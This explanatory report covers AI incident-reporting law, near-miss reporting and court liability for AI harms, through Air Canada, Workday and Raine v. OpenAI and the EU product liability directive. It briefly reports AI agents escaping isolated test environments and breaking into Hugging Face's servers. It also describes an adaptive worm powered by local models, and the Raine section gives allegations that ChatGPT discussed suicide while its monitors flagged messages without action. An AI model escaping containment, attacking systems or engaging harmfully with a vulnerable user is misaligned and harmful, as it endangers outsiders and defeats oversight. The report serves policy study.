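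Another objection is that states should not write these rules at all. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He argued in the order that rules that differ from state to state make compliance harder, especially for start-ups. Representative Ro Khanna, who stands by his opposition to SB 1047, also prefers federal regulation, but he wants a federal AI safety institute to carry it out.

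*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes an emerging patchwork. For incident reports, though, the differences are small. A company that reports to all three states by the 72-hour deadline will comply with each law. Few start-ups train models with more than $10^{26}$ operations, and those that do avoid most of the duties if their revenue is below $500 million. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three laws have effectively created a national standard, since developers will operate in those states anyway.

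The case for a single federal rule is weaker because no such rule exists. In *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, Merken and Scarcella (2026) found no general federal duty to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and every state requires notice when certain personal data leaks. An agent that escapes from a test may trigger none of these rules. The federal incident practices of October 2026 are voluntary.

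All three states let a developer comply by meeting any federal reporting requirements that are at least equivalent to the state's own, once the state has designated them. Illinois also requires the federal rule to include independent audits.

### Reporting near misses

GovAI made seven recommendations in September 2026 to fix the gaps in state and EU reporting rules. The table matches each one with a problem from the cases so far.

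| Recommendation | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | OpenAI received an alert on June 27 but had no duty to tell a regulator |
| Cover training, testing and internal use | The models that attacked Hugging Face were not deployed |
| Require independent investigations of serious events | OpenAI chose the period its outside investigators examined |
| Make it easier to trace agents | Hugging Face could not tell whose agents had attacked it |
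| Specify which data developers must keep | Anthropic found a January break-in in August because it still had the transcripts |
| Try out legal protection for early, candid reports | A frank report can become evidence against the company that wrote it |
| Require repair plans, check them and share the lessons | Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI's public announcement |

Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim explain in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* how a near miss differs from a flaw. A flaw in the software that isolates an AI agent is a hazard, and running an agent in that software creates a dangerous situation. If the agent gets onto the internet but harms nobody, that is a near miss. If it breaks into another company's servers, that is a harm event. The reporting duties in all three states mostly begin with a harm event.

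Near misses are worth reporting partly because they outnumber harmful incidents. Suppose agents escape from tests 200 times a year across the industry, and one escape in 50 harms an outsider. Regulators who hear only about harm will receive about four reports a year. If a new safeguard halves the number of escapes, they should expect two. But even if the safeguard did nothing, chance would produce two or fewer in about one year in four. Regulators who hear about every escape would see a fall from 200 to 100, which is far too large to be due to chance.

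Such counts help only if companies report consistently. Whether an event "could have caused harm" is a judgement, and a company that thinks an event was harmless will not report it. A rule tied to something observable would avoid this problem. For example, it could require developers to report whenever an agent reaches the internet from an environment meant to be isolated. That rule would also produce far fewer reports than one covering every suspicious action, and companies could report less clear-cut events voluntarily.

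Reports are also hard to compare. Matias and Zhang (2026) warn in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that no standards exist for AI incidents or for analysing them afterwards. If one company counts a thousand escapes from the same faulty test as one event and another counts each escape separately, their totals can't be meaningfully compared.

### Protecting candid reports

The best-known argument for legal protection comes from aviation. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the TWA crew.

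The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a confidential reporting system in 1975 and soon asked NASA to run it, because pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA removes names from the reports before sharing their contents. The FAA generally does not use the reports to punish people, and it waives penalties for many unintentional violations if the person files within ten days. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

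According to Wei and Heim, the separation between NASA and the FAA matters because few reporting systems aim both to help people learn from failures and to hold someone responsible for them, as the two aims call for opposite designs. The FAA now has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers, including pilots, air traffic controllers and technicians.

In Illinois, developers must send incident reports to the attorney general, who is also the only official who can sue them for penalties under the law. California keeps reports confidential, but neither state gives a company immunity for what it admits in a report.

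Because reporting is compulsory, a company that doesn't report takes a risk too, but the risk may be small. If filing a report raises the chance of a $10 million settlement by 20 percentage points, it costs the company $2 million on average. California's maximum penalty for failing to report is $1 million, and the company pays it only if someone finds out. A company that considers only the money would therefore not report. Legal protection would make reporting less expensive, and higher penalties and more inspections would increase the expected penalty for not reporting.

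Victims and prosecutors have good reasons to resist broad legal protection for incident reports. A company's own report may be the best evidence of what it knew and when. Cruise's false crash report became the basis of a criminal charge, and a rule that kept such reports out of court would have removed the threat of such a charge. A company could also report quickly to keep evidence out of court that it expected to have to hand over. If reports are confidential, the people harmed may not learn that they have a claim.

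The comparison with pilots is also imperfect. The aviation system protects an individual who admits a mistake and who would probably have died in any crash the mistake caused. Protection for AI reports would mainly benefit a company whose managers face no such danger. The aviation system also does not protect reports of accidents, so it is a much better precedent for protecting reports of near misses than reports of events like the Hugging Face break-in.

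A narrower rule could meet most of these objections. The law could stop a regulator from using a near-miss report as evidence for a fine, but still let prosecutors and victims obtain the underlying logs. A company would lose the protection if it left out important facts, as Cruise did, or if somebody was harmed. A body without enforcement powers could receive the reports, as NASA does. GovAI proposes only to pilot such arrangements, which is sensible because nobody yet knows how many more reports AI companies would file.

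### Models that no developer can watch

All of these reporting duties depend on the developer being able to discover what its model did. Developers of open-weight models often can't, because they receive no logs from the machines of people who download the models. SB 53 treats publishing the weights as deployment, so the developer of a large enough model must issue a transparency report at release. The developer has no duty to monitor the model afterwards, and the reporting period may never start because it runs from the developer's discovery of an incident.

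The law also usually doesn't cover someone who modifies a downloaded model. A frontier developer must itself have used enough computation to reach the threshold, so a start-up that does a little fine-tuning on a huge open model would probably not qualify, and neither would its customers.

In their memo for Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, Matias and Zhang say this gap is more worrying than the escapes from companies' tests. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads. No AI company would have to be involved after the download, so no developer's monitoring would detect the worm. Matias and Zhang also object to computation thresholds, because a small model that can act on its own with powerful tools may be more dangerous than a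 large one that only answers questions. They would judge risk by a system's autonomy, its tools and where people use it.

Wei and Heim recommend collecting reports along the whole supply chain. A cloud company might notice an agent attacking other machines, a business might find that its assistant had deleted records, and a website that distributes models might receive complaints about one of them. They describe a precedent in pesticides, whose makers cannot watch every farm, so American authorities gather information from farm workers, doctors, laboratories and poison control centres. Reports from several sources can also fill in details that any one of them lacks.

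A wider reporting duty would burden small firms that have no safety staff, and many would not know which model their software contained. Matias and Zhang therefore want the state to make reporting easy. A short form would help, as would requiring sellers of AI agents to tell customers which model the agents use. Such a system would mostly reveal accidents. Someone who deliberately released a worm like the Toronto researchers' would not report it, so the authorities would have to learn about it from the people whose machines it infected.

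## Who answers in court for what an AI system does

Only the state can seek penalties under the incident reporting laws in California and Illinois. A person who wants compensation for harm has to sue under more general rules, such as those on negligence, discrimination or defective products. They also have to prove what the AI system did, and the company they are suing often holds the records they need.

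| Dispute | Who is said to be responsible | Legal theory | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moffatt v. Air Canada | The deployer, Air Canada | Negligent misrepresentation | Moffatt won in February 2024 |
| Mobley v. Workday | The developer, Workday | Discrimination, as an agent of the employers that used its software | No ruling on whether Workday discriminated |
| Raine v. OpenAI | OpenAI, which both developed and deployed ChatGPT, and its chief executive | Defective product and negligence | Allegations, which OpenAI disputes |

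### An airline and its chatbot

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot said Moffatt could buy a ticket immediately and apply for the lower fare within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund. Business Law Today reports that the airline later admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said it had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot.

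Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. According to Mondaq's summary, the tribunal found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care and had carelessly given false information, and that Moffatt had relied on it and lost money. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. In a passage quoted by the lawyer Barry Sookman (2024), the tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" that in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity. The chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, so the airline was responsible for what it told customers. Moffatt received about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

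Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, and Air Canada had admitted in writing that the answer was misleading. The airline did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was. Moffatt did not have to find out why the chatbot had gone wrong or who had built it, because the airline was responsible either way. Without the screenshot, Moffatt would probably have needed Air Canada's log of the conversation.

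The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, but its reasoning relies on the ordinary principle that a business is responsible for what it tells its customers. That principle does not depend on how the chatbot works.

### Job applicants against a software supplier

Moffatt could read the chatbot's mistake, but a job applicant usually sees only the rejection. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he was rejected for all of the more than 100 jobs he applied for through Workday's recruitment platform. In 2023 he sued Workday, rather than the employers, alleging that its screening software discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday denies this.

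American discrimination law covers employers and their agents. In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024), Judge Rita Lin let Mobley's claim proceed on the theory that employers had delegated part of their hiring to Workday. She gave the example of a supplier that secretly programs its tool to reject everyone who attended a historically Black college. The employers would not know, so they would not be discriminating intentionally. If the law did not cover the supplier either, apparently nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

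Lin limited this theory to vendors whose software helps decide whom to hire. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent. She also dismissed Mobley's claims that Workday was an employment agency and that it had discriminated on purpose. The remaining federal claims allege disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group whether or not anyone intended it to.

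At that stage a judge must assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so Lin did not find that Workday had discriminated. She did consider what evidence made the claim plausible. Mobley said he sent one of his applications at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m., which suggested that software had made the decision. Workday also advertised on its website that its product could save time by "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward".

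Workday later argued that it does not recommend applicants or screen them out. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Judge Lin compared this with a statement on Workday's website advertising AI-driven "job recommendations". Workday had also described a tool that grades the match between each applicant's skills and a job from "strong" to "low". A company that advertises a capability will therefore have trouble denying it in court. Lin allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so.

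To prove the claim, the applicants need to know whom the software scored, how old those people were and what happened to their applications. They have struggled to get this information.

- **Test data by group.** The applicants asked for the data on race, age and other groups that Workday had used to check its models for bias. Workday replied that "no such data exists", and the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) accepted this.
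- **Bias tests.** On May 29, 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that attorney-client privilege protected Workday's bias-testing data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, explain that Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice.
- **Applicants' records.** Beeler also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' records of applicants. According to CDF Labor Law (2026), Workday's contract says that the customers own this material. Some of those customers had told the applicants to ask Workday.

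The applicants won access to Workday's reports on its own workforce because the company uses the same tools to hire its staff. Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed* reports that Lin upheld the ruling on privilege on June 24.

Two days earlier, Lin had let claims under California law go ahead, along with a claim that the software uses signs of disability such as gaps in work history. Workday responded that it rigorously tests its products to confirm they do not harm protected groups, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Workday had also mentioned its bias testing in a public "AI Fact Sheet", but Beeler decided that this did not oblige it to disclose the results, so applicants and employers have no way to check these statements.

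In July 2026 Lin refused to let Workday appeal early on the age claim, as Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on November 10 Workday asked her to break up the group of 15,000, arguing that there was no evidence its AI had scored most of them. Workday says that the applicants' expert did not analyse age because the data they obtained does not include it. It also says that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and the nearly 500 that had not. Lin will hear the arguments on March 9, 2027.

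Comparing employers with and without the features is sensible, but applicants' own accounts are too crude for it. Suppose employers normally interview 5% of older applicants, and a feature halves that to 2.5%. Applicants would then fail to get an interview 97.5% of the time instead of 95%, which would feel much the same to each of them. By the formula used earlier for Claude's bugs, a researcher would need about 900 applications with the feature and 900 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The applicants have together sent far more than that, but the researcher would also need to know their ages, their qualifications and which features each employer had switched on at the time.

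### A family's case against OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT about self-harm. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August. Their *First Amended Complaint* also names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. They claim that ChatGPT was defectively designed and lacked proper warnings, and that OpenAI was negligent.

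According to Tech Policy Press, the parents' lawsuit alleges that OpenAI's own systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with over 50% confidence and 23 with over 90%. ChatGPT allegedly mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as Adam did. Fortune (2025) reports that the chatbot also allegedly offered crisis resources sometimes, but often did not.

The complaint also alleges that OpenAI could stop dangerous conversations or send them for human review. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* says the parents contrast this with requests for copyrighted material, which OpenAI does block. If the allegations are right, the monitor worked much of the time but led to no effective action, much as OpenAI's hacking test continued after the security alert of June 27.

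Adam's parents claim, according to Courthouse News, that OpenAI's monitor scored the last image he sent at 0% for self-harm risk, although months of earlier messages made its meaning clear. A system that scores each message separately can miss such context. OpenAI could have had a rule that alerted a person after, for example, five messages from one account scored above 90%. With 23 such messages, Adam's account would have triggered the alert at the fifth, whatever the final image scored.

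If OpenAI's systems calculated the scores during the conversations, they are evidence of what the company had detected, but if someone ran the messages through OpenAI's moderation tool later, they show only what it could have detected. Even a score calculated during a conversation does not prove that any employee saw it. OpenAI's internal logs could settle when the scores were calculated and whether an employee saw them.

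OpenAI filed its answer on November 25, 2025. It called the death a tragedy but said that the full chat history showed ChatGPT had not caused it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's claims that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he told the chatbot his suicidal thoughts had begun several years before he first used it. Both sides rely on the same conversations, and both sets of numbers could be accurate. A court would still have to decide whether those referrals were an adequate response and whether a safer design would have prevented the death.

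The parents have also used OpenAI's published policies in their case. According to a summary of their amended claim, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), they allege that the company twice removed suicide-prevention safeguards to increase engagement. They now accuse OpenAI of intentional misconduct instead of reckless indifference. A record of who changed the safeguards, when and why could support or refute this accusation.

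Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three new lawsuits against OpenAI on October 16, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* describes families in San Francisco who do not yet know whether they can hold the company legally responsible.

### Whether it pays to know less

Records can help a victim prove a claim and can show that a company knew about a danger and did nothing, so a company might conclude that it is safer to know less. In a lawsuit over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That defence would be harder to make if one of its monitors had alerted an employee.

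A hypothetical example shows when the incentive is harmful. Suppose a system injures ten people a year, and each injury costs €1 million. Without logs, victims can prove only 20% of their claims. Monitoring would prevent four of the injuries, but its records would help the other six victims prove 60% of their claims.

| | Injuries | Claims that succeed | Average cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
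| No monitoring | 10 | 20% | €2.0 million |
| Monitoring | 6 | 60% | €3.6 million |
| No monitoring, but courts count missing records against the company | 10 | 70% | €7.0 million |

In the first two rows, the company saves money by not monitoring, even though more people are hurt. Monitoring becomes cheaper once victims of an unmonitored system win more than 36% of their claims. (The example leaves out the cost of the monitoring itself and any damage to the company's reputation.)

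None of the three disputes proves that a company monitored less to avoid liability. Workday may have had ordinary reasons not to hold data on race or age, which many applicants prefer not to give. But lawyers have drawn lessons from Workday's success. Maatman and colleagues advise companies to have lawyers direct their bias tests so that the results stay privileged. Houston Harbaugh gives similar advice and warns companies not to use a favourable result in their defence unless they are willing to hand over the data.

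This advice encourages testing that outsiders cannot see. Its defenders can argue that companies will test more thoroughly if the results cannot be used against them, and the same argument supports protecting candid incident reports. But incident reports reach a regulator, and Beeler protected Workday's bias tests partly because the company had not sent the data to one.

Several kinds of rule reduce the advantage of knowing less:

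- **Duties to keep evidence.** American courts can penalise a company that destroys relevant records when it expects a lawsuit. This does not help if the company never made the records.
- **Duties to create records.** The EU's AI Act will require automatic logs for high-risk systems. California's employment rules, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep data from automated hiring decisions for four years.
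- **Rules that count a lack of testing.** The same California rules make evidence of anti-bias testing, or the absence of it, relevant to a discrimination claim. Houston Harbaugh points out that rules pushing employers towards routine audits also make it harder to claim that a test was only for legal advice.
- **Liability that does not depend on knowledge.** Negligence law asks what a careful company would have known. Strict product liability goes further, because the maker of a defective product can be liable even if it took care.

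### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) uses the last approach and adds rules about missing evidence. Member states must apply it to products first sold or put into use on or after December 9, 2026. Products already on the market stay under the 1985 directive, although a substantial modification may bring them under the new one. A directive takes effect through national laws, so a victim in a country that misses the deadline may have trouble relying on it against a private company.

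The new directive lists software as a product, and its preamble says this includes AI systems and cloud software. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for the result. The preamble also says that information is not a product. A chatbot's developer might therefore argue that a harmful answer is only information, and courts will have to decide whether that excuses a defect in the system that produced it.

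A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how a company presents the product, including its stated capabilities, and the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. A manufacturer is usually not liable if the defect probably arose after the sale, but it cannot use that defence if the defect came from software, an update, or the lack of an update needed for safety, and these were within its control. Failing to notice a defect is also no defence, unless scientific and technical knowledge at the time made it impossible to discover. These rules give a developer that can still update its product a strong reason to watch for faults.

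Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that is not purely for professional use, and loss of data that they do not use professionally. It would not have helped Moffatt, who lost only money, or Mobley, who says he lost a fair chance at a job. It could cover an injury like the one alleged in Raine if it happened in the EU. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive to make other claims about AI, including discrimination claims, easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

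Victims still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive helps them get evidence. A claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court can also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form rather than as raw logs.

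Second, the court presumes some facts unless the company disproves them.

| What the court presumes | When |
|---|---|
| A defect | The company fails to disclose evidence as ordered |
| A defect | The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm |
| A defect | An obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use |
| That the defect caused the damage | The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect |
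| Either or both | Proof is excessively difficult, often for technical reasons, and the claimant shows that what the court is to presume is likely |

### How a missing log can shift the burden of proof

Suppose a woman with diabetes uses an app that calculates insulin doses. The maker starts selling it in January 2029, when the AI Act's logging rules will cover high-risk AI in regulated products, including this app. She needs one unit of insulin for every 10 grams of carbohydrate, so she should inject 6 units for a meal with 60 grams. The app recommends 16. She injects them, collapses and goes to hospital.

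Her insulin pen recorded the 16 units, and a photograph of the meal supports her estimate of 60 grams. The maker suggests that she typed 160 by mistake, in which case 16 units was the correct dose for that entry. The app's log should contain both the number she entered and the dose it recommended.

| The log | What follows |
|---|---|
| Shows that she entered 60 | She can prove the defect directly |
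| Shows that she entered 160 | Her claim is much weaker, though she could argue that a safe app would have questioned such a large meal |
| Exists, but the maker refuses to disclose it after a court order | The court presumes a defect |
| Does not exist, because the maker left out the logging that the law required | The court presumes a defect, since the app broke a mandatory safety rule |
| Does not exist, and no law required it | She has to show that proof is excessively difficult and that a defect is likely |

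In the fourth row, she no longer has to prove what she typed. The directive's preamble gives missing log equipment as an example of a broken safety rule, so the court presumes that the app was defective. Dangerously low blood sugar is typical of an insulin overdose, so the court also presumes that the defect caused her injury. The maker can try to disprove both presumptions. It could run the same version of the app with 60 grams and show that it recommends 6 units. But that would not rule out an occasional fault, and without her log the maker may be unable to show that she typed 160.

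The last row is much less favourable to her. A company cannot disclose a log it never made, so the court may be unable to hold a failure to disclose against the maker. The photograph and the pen's record might persuade a judge that a defect was likely, but a claimant without them could lose.

A maker could also keep its logs for the AI Act's six-month minimum and have none left when a victim sues, because victims generally have three years to sue after they learn of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. Keeping logs for as long as people can sue would solve this but would mean storing sensitive health data for years. One compromise would be to delete most logs early but keep those connected to a complaint or a known injury.

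### Dividing the loss

Many products have more than one maker. The insulin app's maker might have built it on another company's general-purpose model, and a clinic might have supplied it to the patient. Each can have a different legal position under the directive.

- **The app maker** is liable as the manufacturer, including for a defective component that it chose to build in.
- **The model's developer** is also liable if its model was defective and made the app defective. It escapes liability if the fault came from the app's design or from the app maker's instructions.
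- **The clinic** is not liable under the directive just for using the app. It becomes a manufacturer if it puts its own name on the app, or if it substantially modifies the app and then puts it into use. National negligence law may apply in any case.
- **The user** may receive less, or nothing, if her own fault contributed to the injury.

If two companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can recover the full amount from either. The company that pays can then try to recover a share from the other under national law. This largely spares the victim from having to work out how far each company was responsible, but the companies still have to settle that between themselves. A record of the model version, the app's instructions and the model's output would help show which company's work had failed.

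Contracts can change how much each company ends up paying. Suppose the patient's loss is €300,000, and a court finds the model's developer two-thirds responsible. The app maker pays the patient in full and would normally recover €200,000 from the developer, but their contract caps the developer's liability at one year's fees, €40,000. If that cap is valid under national law, the app maker bears €260,000 of the loss. It could bear the whole amount if it had also given the developer an indemnity, a promise to cover the developer's losses.

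Neither clause reduces what the patient receives, because the directive does not let companies limit their liability to victims by contract. The loss falls on whichever company had less bargaining power. Nissenbaum's barrier of ownership without liability can therefore survive between businesses even where the law removes it for consumers. The directive makes one exception for small firms, which lets a larger manufacturer agree in advance not to claim the money back from a small company that supplied the defective software.

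Several large AI developers promise to defend and indemnify business customers against copyright claims over their models' output, but these promises do not usually cover injuries caused by a wrong answer. In Mobley, the agent theory could make both Workday and its customers liable for the same screening, and their contracts might then determine who ultimately pays.

Insurance can spread losses that a company could not afford alone, but ordinary policies may not cover AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many American insurers, introduced optional general liability clauses that exclude claims arising from generative AI. The broadest excludes bodily injury and property damage as well as harms such as defamation. An insurer that adopts this clause could refuse to pay for an injury caused by a chatbot, and the company would have to pay itself unless it had bought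 separate cover.

The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London began backing a policy from the start-up Armilla, which assesses a model and then covers some losses if it performs worse than expected. Policies like these give companies a financial reason to monitor their systems, because neither side can tell whether performance has fallen below the insured level unless someone measures it. Insurers also have a reason to check the developer's stated capabilities before setting a price.

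Insurance does not guarantee that victims will be paid, because a policy may have a low limit or exclude the relevant harm. The EU directive allows, but does not require, member states to compensate victims through a special fund if the liable companies are insolvent. The Commission must report by December 2030 on how the directive is working, including whether companies can get product liability insurance.
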